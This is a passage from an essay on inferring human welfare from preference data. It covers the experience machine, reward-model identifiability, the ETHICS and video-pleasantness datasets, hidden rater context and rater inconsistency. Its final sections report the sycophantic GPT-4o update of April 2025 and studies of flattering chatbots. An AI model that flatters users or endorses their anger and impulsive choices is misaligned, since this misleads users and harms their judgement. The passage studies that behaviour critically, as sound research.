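These figures may not give the weights directly. A direct reading assumes that only reality and pleasure matter in Boris's case, because his life is already split and participants are asked to ignore his dependants. Rowland's result would then put the weight of reality at 2.21. Since reality trails by 0.18 in Weijers's version, the machine's extra pleasure would be worth 2.21 + 0.18 = 2.39. The shift of 1.84 would be the combined weight of duty and the present life, which three surveys cannot separate.

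These estimates are only illustrative, because the surveys also differed in their participants and wording. Some of the 1.84 may come from Weijers's new question about what is best for Boris. A factorial design would give similar participants texts that differ only in the features being studied.

### Why strong agreement need not mean a large value

Reality's score of 2.21 measures how consistently people choose reality, not how much they value it. Without the seven people in Rowland's survey who chose the machine by mistake, the result is 73 to 1, and the log-odds rise to 4.29. The score nearly doubles, although nobody values reality any more than before. If the one remaining person who chose the machine had also chosen reality, the log-odds would be infinite. Training would then keep raising reality's score unless developers added a penalty for large scores, and the final score would depend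 on that penalty.

Slight preferences can produce strong agreement if people hold them consistently. If everyone thought reality was worth one extra minute of pleasure and nobody made mistakes, everyone would choose reality when both options offered equal pleasure. The freebie problem describes such a case, in which a faint suspicion that reality matters is enough to settle the choice.

Reward models have the same ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model that gives each option an average score and a spread, which represents disagreement among raters. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In this model, if 90% of raters prefer one option, its average lead is about 1.28 times the spread of that lead, but both could be tiny or enormous. The paper proposes adding two anchors, which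 give outside information about how likely an option is to score above a fixed level. For the experience machine, researchers could ask whether each life, considered alone, is good enough by some standard.

Trade-offs against pleasure are another remedy. At equal pleasure, the choice indicates only the direction of the preference. If the machine becomes more pleasant by $p$, the average person is indifferent when $w_P\,p=w_R$, so the value of reality, measured in pleasure, is

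$$p^{*}=\frac{w_R}{w_P}.$$

If both weights are ten times larger because people answer more consistently, the ratio does not change.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 90% of people choose reality when the machine is equally pleasant. In the first group, 75% still choose reality when the machine is one point more pleasant on some scale, 50% at two points, and 25% at three. In the second group, people split evenly at a fifth of a point, and almost everyone enters the machine at one point. People in the first group value reality ten times as much, but Rowland's survey would give the same result for both.

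For this reason, Weijers's near-even split gives more information about the size of the preference than Rowland's 90% does. If reality's weight is 2.21 and the extra pleasure is worth 2.39, reality is worth about 92% of that pleasure. Using 73 to 1 instead of 73 to 8 raises this only to 96%. The machine in Weijers's scenario was "vastly more enjoyable", so on this estimate the typical participant values reality a great deal. But there may be no typical participant, as the split could also arise if nearly half would refuse any machine and the rest would enter for a small gain. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to test several levels of pleasure and collect several answers from each person.

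### Features and reasons

Even a perfect factorial design would separate only the features of a scenario, not people's reasons for caring about them. Someone may want contact with reality because she thinks it is good for her, or because she admires people who face the truth. If $a$ is the prudential part of the weight and $b$ the non-prudential part, then

$$w_R\,\Delta_R=(a+b)\,\Delta_R.$$

Prudential and non-prudential reasons for valuing reality both apply in exactly the same scenarios, those where reality is present, so researchers can estimate only their combined weight, however many scenarios they write.

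Researchers could divide contact with reality into smaller features, such as real company, real achievement and true beliefs. This would show what people value about reality, and Crisp's shared machine is useful for this. But each smaller feature has the same ambiguity. For example, someone may think real achievement is good for the person who achieves something, or only that it is admirable.

Asking a second question can help separate prudential from non-prudential reasons, because it changes which reasons are relevant without changing the scenario. Researchers could run the whole factorial design twice, asking one group which life they would choose and another which life would be better for the person living it. Each feature would then have two weights, one for choice and one for welfare. Two-question studies suggest that some non-prudential reasons may still influence answers about welfare,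 but the design offers a way to estimate that influence.

Imagine that the weight of duty is 0.8 when people choose and 0.2 when they judge welfare. If the duty in the scenario makes no difference to the person's own good, a quarter of it has leaked. Now let the weight of reality fall from 1.0 to 0.7. If a quarter of people's admiration for a real life leaks too, then

$$a+b=1.0,\qquad a+0.25\,b=0.7,$$

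which gives $b=0.4$ and $a=0.6$. So most of the value that people see in reality would be prudential.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that admiration leaks as much as duty does. Silverstein thinks judgements about welfare are especially hard to separate from judgements about what is admirable. If half the admiration leaks, $a$ falls to 0.4, and if 70% leaks, it falls to zero. Still, a critic of the prudential reading would have to argue for a figure like 70%, not just point out that some leakage is possible.

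Asking raters to choose for a stranger as well as for themselves can also separate some reasons. A woman who would be ashamed to live in a machine has a reason to refuse it for herself, but her shame gives her much less reason to keep a stranger out. If people give reality less weight when choosing for a stranger than for themselves, some of the weight they give it in their own case probably comes from personal ideals. This comparison has to hold duty and attachment fixed, because a rater's own children and plans also stop being relevant when she judges someone else's life.

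If the weight stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because people may think contact with reality is good for everyone, or they may admire real lives whoever lives them. Asking them to choose purely for the stranger's sake would help, but the answer would again depend on how the question is worded.

### Whether a weight is a bias

The invented design gives the present life a weight of 1.2, but an AI can't tell from this weight whether to respect it as attachment or remove it as status quo bias. An experiment on artificial data in *ABC-Align* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Each option has 20 features, the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and a biased teacher uses the same formula with shifted weights. The researchers know the right weights because they generated them. An observer who saw only the teacher's choices would find one set of weights and couldn't tell that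 they were partly the result of bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, together with a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour. A woman's refusal to enter the experience machine therefore fits all of these descriptions:

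- She values reality and chooses well.
- She values only pleasure, but status quo bias keeps her out.
- She values only pleasure and always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.
- She wants nothing and refuses by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more scenarios would not rule any of them out. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either. We can turn a description of a woman who values reality and chooses well into one of a woman who hates reality and always chooses badly by reversing both her wants and her planner. This takes hardly any extra information, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.

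A realistic description is probably more complicated than the reflex, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. Anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description would have to include this difference. They argue informally that realistic descriptions are more complicated, but do not prove it.

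*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, argues that choosing between two theories that will always make the same predictions matters a great deal when the theories are about preferences, though it makes no practical difference in physics. An AI that thought the woman valued reality would leave her alone, while one that thought she was merely biased might try to get her into the machine.

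Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Without them, the AI can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible, whatever it does. They point out that people often agree about each other's motives, and infer that people must share such assumptions.

Their theorem also applies to a second question, since answering it is also behaviour. A question about welfare helps only if we assume that people usually understand it and say what they think. We make that modest assumption in most conversations. It is much more controversial to assume that the starting point never gives anyone a good reason to prefer a life. The father who won't exchange his daughter for a cleverer child would reject that assumption.

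In an appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's article, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet, holding a hand that only one other hand can beat. If she wants money, she calls because Bob probably doesn't have that hand. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she calls because she infers from his confidence that he does. The same call fits both aims, even though they are exact opposites. We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, much as philosophers learn more by changing the machine. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make a huge number of normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

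Later research on particular biases has reached similar conclusions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines confirmation bias, which leads people to learn more from feedback that suits them. A biased user can behave just like an unbiased user whose rewards have a different scale, so observation alone can't reveal the bias. The paper suggests deliberately changing the rewards and seeing how the user responds. Kolber did something comparable when he moved people's starting point into the machine. Interventions like these can reveal that a factor affects people's choices, but someone still has to decide whether it should affect them.

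A bias that all raters share is especially hard to detect. *BA-DPO* (2026) divides each rater's bias into the average for all raters and the rater's deviation from it. The average bias depends only on the prompt and the reply, as a real preference would, so the trained system can absorb it as part of the reward. The system can't absorb the individual deviations in this way, because its input doesn't identify the rater. Comparing raters may therefore reveal that a few are unusually cautious, but it would miss a preference for the present life that they all share equally.

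### Raters who answer different questions

Even if each rater has clear reasons, a reward model may combine answers to different questions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data the model receives. They studied a set of comparisons from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful and honest of two replies for half the data, and the more harmless one for the other half.

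In one experiment, researchers trained reward models on judgements of helpfulness, on judgements of harmlessness, and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, and the harmlessness model did so only 3.7% of the time. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful reply to an ordinary request. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, since the helpfulness of these answers partly made up for the harm.

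The same could happen with judgements about lives. Some raters asked for "the better life" will judge welfare, while others will say what they would choose. If Weijers's two surveys differed only in this respect, 45.5% would prefer reality on one reading and 84% on the other. If half the raters adopted each reading, about 65% would choose reality, giving log-odds of 0.61. This figure measures neither welfare nor overall preference, and it differs from the average of the two readings' log-odds, which is 0.74. With a different mix of raters, the share choosing reality could be anywhere from 45.5% to 84%.

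Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, even unlimited comparisons can't always recover an option's average value. In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for poor students, while a minority badly need to know about it. Most comparisons therefore favour leaving the grant out, although including it would do more good on average.

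The reward model will usually rank the options correctly if hidden context affects every option in the same random way. That is unlikely for the experience machine, because how a rater understands "better" will matter much more when a child depends on the person than when nobody does.

Distributional preference learning estimates a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to calculate how much of the variation in scores the replies explained. In one version of the method, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined. Developers can therefore treat a low figure as a sign that something is missing, but they can't use it to determine whether the raters were answering different questions or disagreeing about the same one.

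The range of scores is also useful for avoiding harm. When Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, another version of the method preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time. It was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary combined model at recognising helpful replies. But such caution would favour lives that score reasonably well on every reading of the question, and would not separate welfare from other values.

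If developers know which question each rater answered, they can train separate models and decide openly how to combine them. Working out afterwards which question each rater answered is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

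Suppose half the raters rank real life above a shared machine and a shared machine above a solitary one, while the other half have the opposite ranking. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent and ranked the three lives at random. Ranking all three lives together would distinguish these cases, because the shared machine would always come second if the raters were divided, but only a third of the time if they were indifferent.

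Developers can also learn more from pairs if they record who judged each one. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that learns several scoring functions and weights them separately for each rater. With enough machine scenarios per person, the method might distinguish raters who care mostly about pleasure from those who care mostly about reality. But if two raters gave reality the same weight, one because she thinks it is good for people and the other because he admires it, the method could tell them apart only if the data included a question that they answer differently.

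## Attempts to collect judgements about one kind of value

Developers can try to get raters to answer the same question by asking about one kind of value at a time. AI researchers have collected separate judgements about how pleasant a situation is, how helpful a chatbot's reply is and how harmful it is. None of these is quite a judgement about what is good for a person. Later studies also raise doubts about how far raters agree with each other and how consistent each rater is.

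### Ranking situations by pleasantness

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing language models on morality. One of its five tasks is named after utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much well-being as possible. For this task, Mechanical Turk workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they were for the person in the scenario, taking the perspective of a typical American, not their own. In one pair, someone goes on a first date and her mother insists either on getting a text during the date or on coming along.

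Seven other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers kept a set if a majority agreed with its ranking. This was a looser test than for everyday morality, where four out of five workers had to agree. About 23,000 pairs remained. The researchers trained several language models on these pairs to score scenarios, using the same loss as for a reward model. The best model ranked 81.9% of ordinary test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 67.4% of a harder set made up of the examples on which two smaller models did worst.

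One model's scores had obvious faults. It scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty cup at −1.7, and rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. It also rated "Everyone on Earth died" above "I got into a severe car accident", which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to insensitivity to scale. But the workers had ranked scenarios only by how pleasant they were for one person, and someone who dies along with everyone else may suffer less than someone badly hurt in a crash.

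The researchers also tested the model on a trolley problem, in which pulling a lever makes a train hit one person instead of three. The model gave pulling the lever a higher score, and the researchers called this consistent with utilitarianism. However, the model had learned from judgements about how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, and in this case that person is the one at the lever. In both cases, the researchers treated a score for one person's feelings as a judgement about what is best overall.

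### What the question takes for granted

Hendrycks and colleagues chose pleasantness because pleasure and pain have an especially large influence on well-being, a claim that is compatible with nearly every theory of well-being. But a score for pleasantness is a score for well-being only if hedonism about well-being is true, and the paper mentions that well-being may consist of several things.

A rater asked which of Boris's two possible lives is more pleasant must choose the machine, because the scenario describes it as vastly more enjoyable, and if she compares Molly and Polly, she must call it a tie. Hedonists and their critics would give the same answers, which makes the labels easy to collect. But they agree only because nobody has asked them whether contact with reality is good for Boris or Molly. A developer who then uses the score as a measure of welfare has assumed a mental state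 theory.

This assumption matters in ordinary cases too. One pair in ETHICS compares learning that you have cancer on your birthday with learning it on your wedding day. Not learning it would be more pleasant than either, at least that day. A hedonist can say that knowing is better if it leads to treatment and a longer, happier life. If no treatment exists, it is harder for her to explain why knowing would be better for a patient who simply wants the truth about his own life.

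Judgements of pleasantness are still useful if developers treat them only as judgements of pleasantness. In a factorial design, researchers need to know how much more pleasant one life is than another to work out how much pleasure people would give up for reality. Raters could estimate that difference without taking any view about well-being.

### Comparing how videos feel

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) collected similar judgements about 26,670 silent video clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds. Raters saw the clips in pairs and had to say which one other workers "would think is the most pleasant (and least unpleasant)". If they were uncertain, they could say which they found more pleasant themselves. The instructions told them not to choose the weirdest or most surprising clip, and suggested imagining that they were standing next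 to the person filming.

These instructions combine several questions. A man's fall from a skateboard may be funny to watch on video but upsetting to see in person, and it is painful for the man. The answer scale also ran from "strongly preferring" one clip to strongly preferring the other, but a horror fan may prefer to watch a clip that she finds unpleasant. Even a question about a single value can therefore leave raters unsure whose experience they are judging, and whether they are judging pleasure or preference.

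The best video model predicted 86.7% of the pairwise judgements. It put three or four clips in the right order 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers also predicted the judgements from the emotions that other viewers had reported for each clip. Joy alone predicted only 51% of them, but all 27 emotions together predicted 89.6%, so judgements of how pleasant a clip is apparently reflect a wide range of feelings.

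Mazeika and colleagues explicitly aim to measure well-being. In an appendix, they distinguish what people want, what they choose, and how well off they are as a result. They use the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of cheap pills that are highly addictive but give no pleasure. An AI that tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible would have a reason to get people addicted, because it could then satisfy their cravings. The researchers prefer to measure well-being through pleasure, which they call the least contentious intrinsic good. That is a reason to include pleasure in a measure of well-being, but not to leave out everything else.

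They also worry about a future like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people spend their lives on mindless stimulation, and suggest that AI systems should promote a variety of emotions as well as pleasure. This worry is hard to explain if only pleasantness matters. Promoting a variety of emotions would not settle the dispute about the experience machine either, since a good machine could produce awe, nostalgia and some sadness.

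### Which disagreements the researchers discarded

Nine people judged each pair of clips, and Mazeika and colleagues kept the pair only if at least eight of them agreed. This removes careless answers, but it also removes most pairs about which people really disagree. If a share $q$ of people favours one option, the chance that at least eight of nine randomly chosen raters agree is

$$9q^8(1-q)+q^9+9(1-q)^8q+(1-q)^9.$$

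The table applies this rule to four levels of agreement, two of which come from the surveys about Boris.

| Share favouring one option | Chance of keeping the pair |
|---|---|
| 95% | 93% |
| 90%, as in Rowland's survey | 77% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 55%, as in Weijers's survey | 5% |

The rule would probably keep Rowland's comparison and would almost certainly discard Weijers's. A model trained on the remaining pairs could learn that people favour reality when they lose nothing by choosing it, but could learn very little about how much pleasure they would give up for it.

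Developers can avoid this by keeping every rater's answer and training the model to predict the share of raters who gave each one. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar in a companion collection of 61,046 clips, recording the whole range of emotions that viewers reported.

### Later tests of the labels

Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built *JETHICS*, a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS. It includes pairs of similar situations, labelled by which gives greater well-being. In one pair, dry air either dries a futon or makes someone thirsty. Three or four workers checked each label. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.61 for the whole dataset but only 0.18 for well-being.

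Takeshita and Rzepka suggest that the workers relied on their own conceptions of well-being. If so, using the broader word may have brought the philosophers' disagreement into the labels. But people who share a theory of well-being can still differ in their tastes. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the labels are right, because raters would then often agree by chance. Researchers could test how much the word matters by asking some raters which situation is more pleasant and others which gives greater well-being.

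Workers often disagreed about the examples, and Takeshita and Rzepka dropped those that split the workers. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave the expected answer to 93.4% of a sample of the remaining well-being pairs. This does not show that it understands well-being better than people do, since the sample excluded the difficult examples.

The English labels have problems too. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 of the pleasantness pairs and disagreed with the crowdworkers about 19 of them. They thought 17 needed more context. They also object that the task equates utilitarianism with its hedonistic form. Because they relabelled only 100 pairs, their rate of disagreement for the whole collection could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The philosophers are also not necessarily right in these cases, because what a typical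 American finds pleasant is a psychological question.

Models have improved at the task since 2020. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) reached 81.8% with a simple classifier that used only a language model's embeddings of the text. It also cites a result of 88% for GPT-4 with carefully written prompts. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the two philosophers did, although the samples differed. High accuracy on this task means predicting what American crowdworkers find pleasant, which is narrower than the "wellbeing" in the paper's title.

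Researchers still use the pairs, now partly to study how models work. *Where Paths Split* (2026) used about 13,700 of them to locate components of language models involved in moral reasoning. Its prompt compares situations using the phrase "more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective", which again conflates pleasure with utilitarian value.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked annotators for verdicts and reasons on 500 items from ETHICS. People and models could often agree on a verdict while giving different moral grounds for it. The comparison of grounds left out the utilitarian items, which concern pleasantness, because annotators had explained those in their own words instead of choosing from a list. It is therefore still unknown whether agreement about pleasantness also hides different reasons.

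### Helpful replies and harmless replies

Pleasantness never became a standard label for training chatbots. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from Anthropic, used the ETHICS pairs as a test and found that models trained to score options were better at ranking them by pleasantness than models trained to imitate good examples. But its main aim was an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, and developers later collected judgements about those qualities.

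In 2022, Anthropic published the comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues later studied. For the helpfulness half, workers asked a model for advice or help with a task. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful and chose the *more* harmful of two replies, so the researchers reversed these choices for training. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A year later, Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbot, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

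Collecting helpfulness and harmfulness labels separately makes sense because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. But neither label separates the user's welfare from other values. A reply may help the mother with a career by telling her how to be happier or how to do right by her son. A reply with bad medical advice harms the user, while one with instructions for a weapon may harm strangers. To estimate the user's welfare from these labels, a developer would also need raters to say who benefits or suffers.

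Developers still label several qualities separately, often with AI models as the raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people judged helpfulness and a model judged harmlessness. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated replies for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The developers then averaged the four ratings to choose the preferred reply in each pair. The preference data does not record which quality made the difference, so a flattering reply could win in one pair and a candid reply in another, for opposite reasons. Companies publish much less about their latest closed models, and it is unclear how often they keep these ratings separate during training.

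### Asking the same person again

A clear question produces reliable labels only if people answer it consistently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested people's consistency in *Moral Change or Noise?* by showing them pairs of invented kidney patients and asking which patient should have priority for the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Answers to this one question could therefore depend on the patient's welfare, other people's needs or what participants thought the patient deserved.

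Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

When a comparison was repeated, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when each was ahead on the same number. People changed their answers more often if they took more features into account or spent longer deciding. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise.

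Shortcuts like those Cousins and colleagues describe could explain some of the changes. A person who only counts the features in each patient's favour can decide easily when the count is seven to one, but when it is four to four, she may choose differently each time without having changed her values.

Some participants also changed their overall way of deciding. About half of them tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case developers should trust the earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices. They call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

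People who gave inconsistent answers were harder to predict. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. In most tests on the least stable group, errors also became more frequent as time passed after training.

These results create a difficulty for the method of asking people both what they would choose and what would be better for them. Suppose someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, and her lapses are independent. If researchers ask her the *same* question twice, her two answers will differ with probability

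$$2\times 0.8\times 0.2=0.32.$$

Even if a woman's usual answer is the same for both questions and she gives it 94% of the time, her two answers will differ 11% of the time. So if she refuses the machine but says it would be better for her, she may have a non-prudential reason, or she may just be undecided. Researchers would need to repeat each question and check whether answers differ more between the two questions than between repetitions of the same one.

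### Replies that people like

The easiest label to collect is a user's immediate approval, but training on it can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

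In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

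User feedback was therefore only part of the cause. What users approved of differed from what OpenAI considered good behaviour, but the company's account includes no measurement of whether users ended up worse off. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, and nothing in OpenAI's data showed whether the reply was also good for that user.

An experiment can measure how much people like a chatbot's replies separately from how the replies affect them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), with about 1,600 participants in two experiments. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted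 the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

This is much better evidence than OpenAI's that people can like advice that has bad effects. But people who become less willing to apologise may not be worse off. A man may owe his brother an apology that would do him no good himself, and a woman may be better off without the friend she quarrelled with. The experiment shows that people can like advice that has a bad effect on others, but only suggests that the advice is bad for the user. To measure any loss to users, researchers could contact participants some months later and ask how the conflict had turned out and which kind of advice had been better *for them*.

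*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports that, in conversations about politics, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own qualities, such as intelligence. People can therefore like a conversation without having accurate beliefs afterwards. Whether the users were worse off depends partly on the later effects of their overconfidence. If it causes them no problems and they enjoy it, a hedonist has no reason to say that the chatbot harmed them, but someone who thinks that contact with reality is good for people does.
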